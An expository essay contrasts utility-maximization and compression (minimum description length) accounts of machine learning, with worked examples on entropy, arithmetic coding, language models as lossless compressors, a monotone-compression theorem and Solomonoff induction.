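# Compression and Minimum Description Length as an Alternative to Utility in Explaining Machine Learning

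## Two accounts of what a learning system is doing

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs from data. An engineer sets up a model, a formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure changes those numbers a little at a time until the model does its task well. Image classifiers, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots are all made this way.

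Researchers have two general accounts of what such a procedure accomplishes. The *utility view*, which comes from decision theory and economics, is that all learning consists of raising an expected score. It applies most naturally to systems that act. The *compression view*, which comes from information theory and statistics, is that learning consists of finding a shorter description of the data. It applies most naturally to prediction.

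### Three kinds of learning

*Supervised learning* uses examples labeled with the right answer. In the simplest case, which Rothschild (2026) gives in *The New Associationism*, a system learns to label new pictures from a collection already labeled "cat" or "non-cat". AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, did this with 1,000 categories. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes how the network receives a picture and assigns a probability to each category. An algorithm called gradient descent then uses the correct label to shift the parameters in the direction that would have made the answer less wrong.

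*Unsupervised learning* uses no labels. A clustering program given the heights and weights of a thousand animals might find that they fall into two groups, without being told that they are cats and dogs. Predicting the next word of a text is a borderline case. Nobody labels the text, but the word that actually comes next serves as the right answer, so Butlin treats next-word prediction as very similar to supervised learning.

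In *reinforcement learning* the system acts, receives a number (the reward), and then faces a new situation that depends partly on what it just did. DQN, a system of 2015, learned Atari games from the pixels on the screen and the score. Nobody showed it the correct joystick move, and a move that scores nothing now may be the only route to a position where high scores are possible. DQN's method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from action a in state s. After each move it shifts that estimate in the direction of

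R + γ·Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is what the system currently expects to earn if it makes its best move from the new position. Suppose a move with an estimated value of 4 scores nothing but leads to a position whose best move has a value of 10, and γ is 0.9. The error is 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, so the estimate goes up although the move earned no points. Credit travels backwards along the chain of moves that led to a reward.

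### The utility view

A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, being wet 0, and being dry with free hands 10. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, each weighted by its probability given the act:

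EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) · U(o).

Taking the umbrella yields a utility of 5 in any weather. Leaving it yields an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The size of the numbers matters as well as their order. If the utilities were 4, 2 and 8 instead of 5, 0 and 10, the ranking of outcomes would be the same, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 compared with 4. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, never changes the choice.

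Statisticians bring prediction under this scheme by treating a prediction as an act. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University list the parts: a set of possible actions, information available beforehand, a state of nature, a strategy that maps information to action, and a loss function that measures how bad each action is in each state. If six inches of snow fall, a forecast of five inches was better than a forecast of ten. Lancaster University's *Week 5 Bayesian statistics* defines the loss as negative utility, L = −U, so lowering the average loss is the same as raising an expected score. A classifier's score is the negative of its error on the labels, an unsupervised model's score can be the probability it gives to the data, and DQN's score is the points it collects.

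One formula therefore covers the whole field. It fits reinforcement learning naturally, but it fits the other two kinds of learning awkwardly because the model has no outcome to bring about. The walker's actions change what happens to it, whereas AlexNet's answers during training have no effect on which picture comes next. Butlin points out that the same is true of a language model learning to predict stored text.

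Utility applies to outcomes, which in the umbrella case are ways the world might turn out. A classifier's score applies to its outputs, which don't change whether a photograph shows a panda. The formalism permits defining the outcome as "the answer *panda* to a panda photograph", but the resulting utility function ranks only answers and contains no preference about pandas themselves.

The walker and AlexNet also differ in who does the maximizing. The walker compares two acts and picks one. In AlexNet's training, gradient descent compares the output with the label and alters the parameters, and the network doesn't choose the change. Butlin distinguishes having a function from having a goal. A heart can pump well or badly without being an agent, and he classes AlexNet with the heart. A question on the forum LessWrong, *Why doesn't the presence of log-loss for probabilistic models (e.g. sequence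 prediction)*, blurs this distinction. It starts from the premise that loss functions are utility functions with a minus sign and infers that any capable model must consider truth good. The premise is arithmetically correct, but the inference also needs a reason to think the model itself values what its training score measured, and the arithmetic doesn't provide one.

A defender of the utility view could reply that gradient descent altered DQN's parameters just as blindly. Butlin answers that DQN's learning was sensitive to what its outputs led to, whereas AlexNet's could not be. He accepts the odd consequence that if engineers trained a second network by supervised learning to copy DQN's moves, only the original would be an agent, even though both would press the same buttons, because agency on his account depends on history. That distinction is not much help to anyone who mainly wants to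 know what a system will do. His verdict on language models also covers only base models, which are trained only to predict text. Developers commonly add post-training on demonstrations, preferences or rewards, and reward training can make a model's outputs affect what comes next.

The Alignment Forum post *Instrumentality makes agents agenty* calls it misleading to read a GPT-like base model as an agent with a utility function. This is despite the fact that one could write down a (peculiar) utility function that describes the model, and could even train it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that reproduces the supervised updates, and in the limit get an equivalent result. Rothschild similarly warns that it is "a weak and uninformative claim" to say that every learning problem can be recast as a supervised one, because almost any problem admits some evaluative signal. To be useful,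 the utility view must add something to what the training loss already contains about a trained system, and so must the compression view.

### The compression view

The compression view instead begins with the questions of what a regularity in data is and why finding one in old data should help with new data. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the statistician Grünwald answers the first question by identifying regularity with compressibility, so that a regularity is anything that lets us describe the data in fewer symbols than it takes to write the data out.

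He compares three sequences of 10,000 zeros and ones. The first repeats 0001 2,500 times, and a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin. With overwhelming probability, the shortest program that prints it must contain the whole sequence, so it cannot be compressed. The third has about four times as many zeros as ones, in no evident order. It follows only a statistical law, but it can still be compressed by a constant fraction. Less artificial data can be compressed too. A table of heights and falling times can be shortened by stating the law of fall and then listing only the small deviations from it, and English text can be shortened using a grammar.

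The second half of the question needs an argument, because a description can fit old data by luck. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (Burfoot, 2011) gives a counting argument. A sender and a receiver have the same N pictures, but only the sender has the labels, each of which is yes or no. Sending the labels directly takes N bits. But suppose the two agreed beforehand on a numbered list of |C| rules for labelling pictures. If some rule on the list gets every label right, the sender can send its number instead, which takes log₂|C| bits, plus one bit to announce that a rule was found.

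That rule might have fit the labels by chance. A rule that errs on more than a fraction ε of all pictures gets N random ones right with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, so the chance that any such rule on the list does so is at most |C|(1 − ε)^N. With 1,024 rules, 200 pictures and ε = 0.1, the message shrinks from 200 bits to 11, and the chance that a rule with an error rate above 10% fits all 200 labels is less than one in a million. With only 10 pictures, both the saving and the guarantee disappear, because the rule's number takes as many bits as the labels and the bound is far above 1.

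Burfoot's argument assumes that new pictures come from the same source as the old ones, and it does not guarantee that the list contains a good rule. Within those limits, it supports the claim that the psychologist Gallistel finds most exciting in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, that under reasonable conditions the model that makes the most efficient use of memory for the data in hand also best predicts new data. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used a related idea to argue that unsupervised learning should work. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes how a good description puts recurring regularities in the shared model and whatever is peculiar to one example in the leftover code.

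Some computer scientists go further and equate compression with understanding. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) raises a puzzle for them. Kepler's laws and a stenographer's shorthand both compress the record of the planets' positions, yet we learn about the planets only from Kepler's laws. Shorthand exploits a regularity in how people write. We can't tell from the number of bits saved alone which regularity a compressor has found.

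### Measuring descriptions in bits

A *bit* is a binary digit, 0 or 1. According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Information Theory*, John Tukey coined the term and Claude Shannon made it the unit of information in 1948. A code gives each possible outcome its own string of bits, called a codeword. The *code length* of an outcome is the number of bits in its codeword. *Visual Information Theory* (2015) gives an example with two imaginary people, Bob and Alice, who use only four words. Bob prefers dogs and Alice prefers cats.

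| Word | Bob's frequency | Bob's codeword | Code length | Alice's frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit | 1/8 |
| cat | 1/4 | 10 | 2 bits | 1/2 |
| fish | 1/8 | 110 | 3 bits | 1/4 |
| bird | 1/8 | 111 | 3 bits | 1/8 |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so a listener can cut a stream of bits into words without separators. Shorter codewords rule out more of the alternatives. Once "0" means dog, no other codeword may start with 0, which excludes half of all possible strings. In general, a codeword of length L takes up 1/2^L of the possible strings. The average codeword length is shortest when each word's share of the strings is proportional to how often it occurs, so a word with probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits.

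*Entropy* is the average code length under the best possible code. For Bob it is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per word, compared with 2 bits for a code with four codewords of equal length. The same formula gives about 0.72 bits per symbol for Grünwald's lopsided sequence, which is 80% zeros, so 10,000 symbols need roughly 7,200 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit per toss, so there is no saving.

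If Alice speaks in Bob's code, she uses ⅛·1 + ½·2 + ¼·3 + ⅛·3 = 2.25 bits per word on average. This is the *cross-entropy*, the average code length when outcomes come from one distribution and the code is designed for another. Her own code would need only 1.75 bits. The difference of half a bit is the *KL divergence*, which TU Berlin's *Entropy, Information, Cross-Entropy, and ML as Minimal Description Length* writes as cross-entropy minus entropy. The KL divergence is not symmetric, since Bob needs 2.375 bits per word in Alice's code, 0.625 more than in his own.

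A model's predictions can take the place of Bob's code, with Alice's speech as the data. *Log loss* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. If Alice says "fish" and the model had given that word a probability of 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. Averaged over all her words, the log loss is the cross-entropy. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers minimize this quantity when they train a language model to predict text, so ordinary training already has a "maximum-compression objective". Training can remove only the excess above the 1.75 bits that come from Alice's own unpredictability.

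Suppose training moves the model all the way from Bob's frequencies to Alice's. On the compression view, the description of her speech has become half a bit per word shorter. On the utility view, with minus the log loss as the utility, the expected score has risen from −2.25 to −1.75. These are two descriptions of the same change, and scores can be translated into code lengths in many other cases too, so a falling loss curve doesn't favour either account. Evidence for one over the other would have to come from the finished system's behaviour, and only if the two accounts predict different behaviour, for instance when the system is unsure of an answer or when its outputs start to change its later inputs.

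## How a predictor becomes a compressor and a compressor a predictor

A language model outputs probabilities, while a file compressor such as gzip outputs zeros and ones. Log loss gives the length a message would have under an ideal code built from the model's probabilities, but it doesn't provide the code. An algorithm from the 1970s constructs one that adds at most two bits to the whole message, however long it is. Turning a working compressor into a working predictor is harder and requires an extra condition, which three computer scientists identified in October 2026.

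### The Kraft inequality

Bob's code for his four words is a *prefix code*, one in which no codeword begins another. The codewords' shares of all possible strings, 1/2^L for a codeword of length L, therefore cannot overlap, and together they cannot exceed the whole:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

This is the *Kraft inequality*. Bob's lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 give ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1, so he can't add a fifth codeword without lengthening another. Lengths of 1, 2, 2 and 3 would give 9/8, which is more than 1, so no prefix code can have them.

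Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality has a prefix code with exactly those lengths. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) proves both directions using a line from 0 to 1. Each codeword covers the numbers whose binary fractions begin with it, so 0 covers the stretch from 0 to ½, 10 covers ½ to ¾, and 110 covers ¾ to ⅞. The codewords of a prefix code cover separate stretches. Building a code from a list of lengths involves taking the lengths from shortest to longest and, for each length L, cutting a piece of size 2^(−L) from the left end of the remaining line.

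A probability distribution also divides a total of 1 among outcomes, so each code has a matching distribution. Given a code, 2^(−L(x)) can serve as the probability of x. Given a distribution P, the lengths −log₂ P(x), rounded up to whole numbers, satisfy the inequality, so a code with those lengths exists. Grünwald calls this correspondence the most important observation of his tutorial. He adds that using a code doesn't require believing that the data come from the matching distribution, or from any distribution.

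The rounding can add many bits. Suppose a source emits A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The ideal code length for A is 0.415 bits, but no codeword is shorter than one bit. A code that handles one symbol at a time therefore uses a full bit per symbol, while the entropy is 0.81 bits. Grünwald reduces this overhead by giving the whole sequence a single codeword, so that rounding adds at most one bit in total. A list of codewords for every sequence of 1,000 symbols would have 2^1000 entries, but *arithmetic coding* computes the one codeword the sender needs without building the list.

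### Arithmetic coding on a three-letter string

To encode the string AAB from the same source, the coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. At each step it divides the current interval in proportion to the symbols' probabilities, with A's part on the left, and keeps the part for the symbol that occurred.

| Symbol | Part kept | Interval afterwards | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 to 1 | 1 |
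| A | left three quarters | 0 to 3/4 | 3/4 |
| A | left three quarters | 0 to 9/16 | 9/16 |
| B | right quarter | 27/64 to 36/64 | 9/64 |

The final width, 9/64, is the probability of the string, ¾ × ¾ × ¼. The ideal code length is −log₂(9/64) = 2.83 bits.

The coder now needs a codeword whose stretch of the line lies entirely inside the interval. No three-bit codeword fits, because 011 covers 24/64 to 32/64, which starts too far left, and 100 covers 32/64 to 40/64, which ends too far right. The four-bit codeword 0111 covers 28/64 to 32/64, which fits. The coder can find it without trial and error by rounding the ideal length up, adding one, and keeping that many binary digits of the interval's midpoint. The midpoint is 63/128, or 0.0111111 in binary, and its first four digits after the point are 0111. A codeword chosen this way is never more than two bits longer than the ideal.

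To decode, the receiver repeats the divisions. The codeword 0111 stands for 28/64, which lies in the left three quarters of the line, so the first symbol is A. It is below 9/16, so the second symbol is also A. It is above 27/64, so the third is B. The receiver must know the probabilities and the length of the message, unless the sender includes a symbol that marks the end.

The method saves nothing on AAB, since writing A as 0 and B as 1 takes only three bits. But the overhead doesn't grow with the message. For a string of 750 As and 250 Bs, the ideal length is 811.3 bits, and the method takes 813 while the plain code takes 1,000.

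A language model can supply new probabilities at every step, based on the text so far, provided that the receiver runs the same model. The final width is then the product of the probabilities the model gave to the symbols that occurred, and the negative logarithm of that product is the sum of the log losses. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) states that the expected length of the compressed message is at least the cross-entropy and at most two bits more. Researchers can therefore work out from a model's loss how well it compresses, without running the coder.

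### Language models as file compressors

In the best-known test of this idea, from 2023, Delétang and colleagues attached an arithmetic coder to several language models. They took a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small grayscale image patches and recorded speech, and split it all into 2,048-byte pieces. The largest model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained mainly on text. The researchers left its parameters unchanged and fed it pixels and sound samples as if they were characters. The table gives compressed size as a percentage of original size. The conventional compression programs worked on whole files instead of pieces.

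| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| PNG (an image format) | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 42.9 |
| FLAC (an audio format) | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 | 89.5 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
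| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

(The paper's abstract gives 43.4% for Chinchilla on images and 16.4% on speech, which doesn't match its own table.)

Chinchilla compressed images better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. Its parameters were frozen, so it could only have adapted to pixels by picking up their patterns from the earlier bytes of the same piece. The small Wikipedia model, which lacked that ability, more than doubled the size of the image and speech files because it gave low probabilities to the bytes that occurred, and improbable bytes get long codes.

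The last column adds the size of the model, at two bytes per parameter. Chinchilla's parameters take up 140 gigabytes, so counting them makes the compressed version of a gigabyte of text 140 times as large as the original. If the sender and receiver both already have Chinchilla, the parameters don't need to be sent and can be left out of the count. But the compression view concerns the whole description of the data, which includes the parameters, because they hold much of the information that makes the compressed text so short. When Delétang and colleagues varied the size of their small models, they found a best size for each amount of data, beyond which extra parameters added more bytes than they saved. A prequential code avoids sending the parameters, but the receiver has to repeat the training, which they considered too much computation for the large models.

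Later work has also found that language models compress text well. In 2025 Zhang and colleagues compressed the same Wikipedia file to 10.05% of its size with Llama 3.2, a model with only about a billion parameters. On the same short pieces of the file, gzip reached 48.07%. Compression improves further when the model is a closer match for the data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a language model compressed general chat conversations to 20% of their size, and to 13% after a small amount of extra training on similar conversations.

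The speech result now looks much weaker. Delétang and colleagues had reduced their recordings to 8 bits per sample, whereas CDs use 16 and professional recordings often use 24. Long, Novack and Donahue (2026), in *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio*, tested all three bit depths. They trained models directly on audio and split each sample into bytes, so that a model predicted one of 256 values at a time instead of one of up to 16.7 million. At 8 bits, these models achieved on average more than three times FLAC's compression ratio. At 16 bits, their ratio was 18% higher than FLAC's, which makes files about 15% smaller, and at 24 bits it was 9% lower. One explanation in the paper is that the lowest bits of a 24-bit recording are mostly noise, which no predictor can compress.

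They also tried Llama 2 with no audio training, as in the 2023 experiment. It compressed worse than FLAC on every 16-bit and 24-bit collection. At 8 bits it did better only on spoken digits and sound effects, not on LibriSpeech, where Delétang and colleagues had reported beating FLAC. These results don't affect the link between loss and file size, but they leave much less support for the claim that a model trained on text compresses everything well.

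### Code length and benchmark scores

If compression amounts to learning, models that compress better should also be more capable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), using 31 public models and 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured compression in bits per character on about 100 million characters each of web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers. They chose recent text to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. Models that needed fewer bits per character tended to have higher average benchmark scores, with a correlation of −0.93. A straight line predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about three percentage points, roughly as much as rewording the questions can change a score.

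The study ran all the tests on only the 19 general-purpose models; the others were specialists in code or mathematics. It left the Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because they showed signs of training on the benchmark questions. The correlation was much weaker when the text did not match the task, for instance when compression of web pages was used to predict mathematics scores. The study also covers only base models, since post-trained models no longer predict arbitrary text.

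In *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*, Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) repeated the coding part of Huang and colleagues' study with newer models and found no clear correlation in the original setup. They then added benchmarks covering several programming languages and tasks such as repairing and explaining code, and briefly trained every model further so that badly formatted answers would not count as failures. With these changes, bits per character tracked the logarithm of the score with a correlation of −0.956, and this curve had half the error of a straight line (0.057 compared with 0.115). On this account, Huang and colleagues saw the end of the curve, where it is nearly straight. The fit was worse for single tasks and poor for the database language SQL, and Xuyang, Luo and colleagues don't think it is accurate enough to replace benchmarks.

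*Compression Hacking* (2025) reports a correlation between compression and ability of above 0.8 within each model family, but only 0.445 across different model designs. However, it measures compression by the geometry of a model's internal representations, not by the code length of text. *Information Capacity* (2025) builds on the 2024 result and rates a model's efficiency by how much it compresses text relative to the computing power it uses.

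I would expect some such correlation under almost any theory, because more data and computing power improve both numbers. Like a falling loss curve, it favours neither the compression view nor the utility view, because bits per character is just the log loss in different units.

### From a compressor to a predictor

The Kraft inequality suggests a simple way to turn a compressor into a predictor. To predict the next character, we append each candidate to the text so far and compress the result. A candidate that adds k bits gets a weight of 2^(−k), so candidates that add fewer bits get higher probabilities. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip. Given a Wikipedia passage about the House of Lords, gzip continued it with scrambled letters and punctuation, while Chinchilla produced grammatical sentences about peers.

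gzip is a much weaker compressor than Chinchilla, so some of that gap was inevitable. The method also has a flaw of its own. Compressed files contain whole numbers of bits, so the weights of any two candidates differ by a factor of 1, 2, 4 and so on. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the closest available pair is 2/3 and 1/3, which costs an extra 0.014 bits per symbol. The loss recurs at every symbol and reaches 14,000 bits after a million of them.

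Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, found a method that incurs no such loss, provided that the compressor preserves order. A compressor is order-preserving, or *monotone*, if messages in dictionary order always get codewords in dictionary order. Their theorem concerns programs that run in a reasonable time (polynomial in the length of the message) and has two halves:

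- If a next-token predictor has an expected loss within δ bits of the entropy, it yields an order-preserving compressor whose expected length is within δ + 2 bits of the entropy.
- If an order-preserving compressor has an expected length within δ bits of the entropy, it yields a next-token predictor whose expected loss is also within δ bits.

These figures apply to complete messages, so the two bits are a one-time cost.

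Arithmetic coding proves that a predictor can be turned into a compressor. It arranges the messages' intervals from left to right in dictionary order, so the codewords follow the same order. The coder can find the left edge of a message's interval without listing all the earlier messages. For each position in the message, it adds the probability that another message matches it before that position and has a symbol from earlier in the alphabet there. The number of probabilities it needs from the model grows only in proportion to the message length times the alphabet size.

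The second half starts from a compressor and feeds it random bits. The table shows this for the arithmetic code for all three-letter strings from the source with P(A) = 3/4. The longest codeword has seven bits, so there are 128 possible random inputs.

| String | True probability | Codeword | Random inputs that produce it | Model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.422 | 001 | 56 | 0.438 |
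| AAB | 0.141 | 0111 | 24 | 0.188 |
| ABA | 0.141 | 1010 | 12 | 0.094 |
| ABB | 0.047 | 101110 | 12 | 0.094 |
| BAA | 0.141 | 1101 | 12 | 0.094 |
| BAB | 0.047 | 111010 | 6 | 0.047 |
| BBA | 0.047 | 111101 | 5 | 0.039 |
| BBB | 0.016 | 1111111 | 1 | 0.008 |

We draw seven random bits. If they begin with a codeword, we output that codeword's string. Otherwise, we output the string whose codeword most closely precedes the bits in order, or AAA if no codeword precedes them. Of the 128 possible inputs, 8 produce AAB because they begin with its codeword, 0111, and another 16 match no codeword but produce AAB by the second rule.

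A string with a codeword of L bits therefore gets a probability of at least 2^(−L), so the model's log loss on it is at most L bits. In this example, the code averages 3.91 bits per string, while the model's cross-entropy is 2.50 bits, close to the entropy of 2.43. The model does better than the code because the construction uses the many inputs that match no codeword.

The model calculates next-symbol probabilities by counting inputs. Of the 128 inputs, 80 produce a string that begins with AA, and 24 of those produce AAB, so the model gives B a probability of 24/80 = 0.3 after AA (the true value is 0.25). For real text, there are far too many inputs to count one by one. A compressor that scrambles the order of messages could put the inputs for a given beginning anywhere. But messages with the same beginning are next to each other in dictionary order, so if the compressor preserves that order,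 their inputs also form an unbroken run. The program can then count them by finding both ends of the run, repeatedly halving the search range.

### Why order matters

Mazor and colleagues show that no method can work without the condition if *one-way functions* exist. These are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly invert. Nobody has proved that they exist (a proof would settle whether P equals NP), but modern cryptography depends on them.

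Cryptographers can build a pseudorandom generator g from a one-way function. It stretches n random bits x into 2n bits g(x) that no efficient program can tell from coin tosses. Let each message consist of g(x) followed by x. The ideal compressor drops the first 2n bits and keeps x, and the receiver recomputes g(x). The code takes n bits, which is exactly the entropy, and compression and decompression are both fast. But the code doesn't preserve the order of the messages, because g scrambles it.

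An efficient predictor has to read the message from the left and cannot distinguish the first 2n bits from coin tosses, so it loses about one bit on each. If it did noticeably better, anyone could use it to tell the generator's output from random bits, because strings to which it gave unusually high probability would probably come from the generator. The predictor's total loss is therefore at least nearly 2n bits, while the compressor needs only n. The gap grows with the length of the message, so no fixed allowance, such as two bits, can cover it.

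A similar but more familiar case is a file that lists the product of two enormous primes and then the primes themselves. A compressor can store the primes and leave out the product. A program that predicts the file digit by digit must encode the product first, and unless it can factor the number, it needs more bits to encode the primes as well. If the file listed the primes first, the program could multiply them to predict the product.

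Mazor and colleagues also prove a converse. If one-way functions don't exist, even in a slightly weaker sense, then every efficient compressor, whether or not it preserves order, yields an efficient predictor that is almost as good.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) has a title that holds in one direction, since every predictor gives a compressor, and a model trained on log loss gives an order-preserving one. The converse, that every compressor gives a predictor, holds for all codes only if computing time is unlimited. With realistic limits, a system can have the shortest possible description of its data and still be unable to predict what comes next. Messages built from pseudorandom generators are artificial, and the theorem doesn't show how often structure is hidden this way in ordinary data. Still, the compression view usually includes the claim that a learner who finds a short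 description can also predict, and that claim needs to be restricted to certain kinds of description.

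## Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor

With unlimited computing time, a predictor can exploit every short description of its data, even one that no efficient program can find because that would require inverting a one-way function. Ray Solomonoff described such a predictor in 1964. It runs every possible program, keeps those whose output agrees with the data so far, and gives the shorter ones more weight. Supporters of the compression view treat it as the ideal learner because its total error on any source that a computer can simulate stays below a finite limit that depends on the length of the shortest program for that source. No computer can run it, and philosophers dispute what it justifies.

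### The shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal computer print x and stop. A universal computer can imitate any other computer, given the right interpreter. K(x) is low for Grünwald's repetitions of 0001 and almost certainly about 10,000 for his 10,000 coin tosses. Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s.

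The length of a program depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose the shortest Python program for x takes 2,000 bits, and a Python interpreter written in some other language takes 100,000. The interpreter followed by the program is then a program for x in the other language, with a length of 102,000 bits. In general, for any two universal computers U and V,

K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c,

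where c is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on x. This is the *invariance theorem*. For a gigabyte of data, 100,000 bits hardly matter, but for a string with a 2,000-bit program they swamp everything else. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that if we fix the string first and choose the computers afterwards, the difference "can be literally anything".

No program can calculate K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That short program would then be a description of the string far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity. We can only find upper limits on K, since K(x) is no greater than the length of any program that prints x.

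### From random bits to predictions

Solomonoff's construction feeds the universal computer coin tosses instead of a program. The chance that the tosses begin with one particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), so short programs turn up more often. The probability that the output begins with x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum covers the programs p whose output begins with x and ℓ(p) is the length of p. The sum counts each program only up to the bit at which x is complete, so no program in it begins another, and by the Kraft inequality the total cannot exceed 1. As Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, explain, the sum includes programs that continue past x because their continuations supply the predictions. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the ratio M(x1)/M(x), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs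 that print a 1 next.

Some programs print x and then hang, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 add up to slightly less than 1. Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* corrects this by dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum.

A toy computer with four programs shows how the weights change. One program prints zeros forever (2 bits), one copies further coin tosses to the output (3 bits), one repeats 01 (4 bits), and one repeats 0001 (6 bits). Their starting weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/64, a ratio of 16 : 8 : 4 : 1. The table gives each program's percentage of the remaining weight as the sequence 00010001 arrives.

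| Data so far | Zeros | Coin | 01 repeated | 0001 repeated | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 55.2 | 27.6 | 13.8 | 3.4 | 0.138 |
| 0 | 64.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0.240 |
| 00 | 84.2 | 10.5 | 0 | 5.3 | 0.053 |
| 000 | 88.9 | 5.6 | 0 | 5.6 | 0.083 |
| 0001 | 0 | 33.3 | 0 | 66.7 | 0.167 |
| 00010001 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 97.0 | 0.015 |

A program that tosses no coins keeps its whole weight until its first wrong bit, when its weight falls to zero. The coin program's weight never reaches zero, but it halves at every step because only half of the possible tosses match the data. The mixture gives the fourth bit a probability of only 0.083, for a log loss of 3.6 bits. But the mixture's total log loss stays below log₂ 29 = 4.86 bits however long the sequence continues, because the correct program began with 1/29 of the weight and never loses any.

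### The error bound

The argument for the full mixture is the same. Let μ be any source whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program for it. That program is one of those in the mixture, so for every string x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

The mixture is said to *dominate* μ. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides shows that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the true source by at most K(μ) bits, on every string of every length. (Hutter's version adds a constant that depends on the computer but not on the source.)

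Averaged over the strings that μ produces, this excess is the KL divergence between μ and the mixture. It is also the sum of the divergences at the individual steps. If the true probability of a 1 at some step is y and the mixture's is z, a standard inequality states that

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

The right-hand side is the divergence at that step in natural-logarithm units, of which a bit contains ln 2, or about 0.693. Adding up the steps gives Solomonoff's bound:

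expected total of (y − z)² ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ) ≈ 0.347 · K(μ).

The factor of ½ is close to the best possible at this step. When y = 0.5 and z = 0.6, the two sides of the inequality are 0.0200 and 0.0204. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) states the bound with ln 2 instead of ½ · ln 2, but it adds the squared errors for both symbols, which doubles the left side as well.

For a source with a 1,000-bit program, the expected total squared error is therefore at most about 347 over an infinite sequence. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the mixture can be that far off at most about 34,700 times on average. If the source is deterministic, the total log loss cannot exceed 1,000 bits. Someone who always guesses the bit the mixture considers more probable will be wrong at most 1,000 times, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit to that loss.

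With a random source, even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes errors. Hutter compares this forecaster with Solomonoff's predictor when each guesses at random according to its own probabilities. If the forecaster is expected to make E errors, he proves that Solomonoff's predictor is expected to make at most H + √(2EH) more, where H is 0.693 · K(μ). If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and E is one million, that is at most about 38,000 extra errors, or 4% more.

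These bounds do not limit when the errors happen. A source with a short program can print zeros for a billion steps and then change its behaviour.

### Why no computer can run it

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. In Sterkenburg's short version of the proof, we calculate any given computable predictor's probabilities for the next bit, then make the next bit one to which it gave at most ½. Repeating this produces a computable sequence on which the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol. Several works therefore treat the incomputability of M as necessary for a bounded error, and *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) calls it "not a bane but a requirement".

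A computer can still approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. The sum can only rise, but the calculation doesn't show how far it remains below M(x). The predictions are ratios of two such sums, so they can move in either direction as the calculation continues. Getting a prediction requires stopping at some point. If a program chooses when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that every usable approximation lacks the one property that made the ideal attractive.

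Li and Teng consider an approximation whose expected log loss over the whole sequence is within η bits of the mixture's. Its total squared error on a source μ can still reach the order of K(μ) + η · 2^K(μ). If K(μ) is 1,000 bits, the second term is about 10^301 · η.

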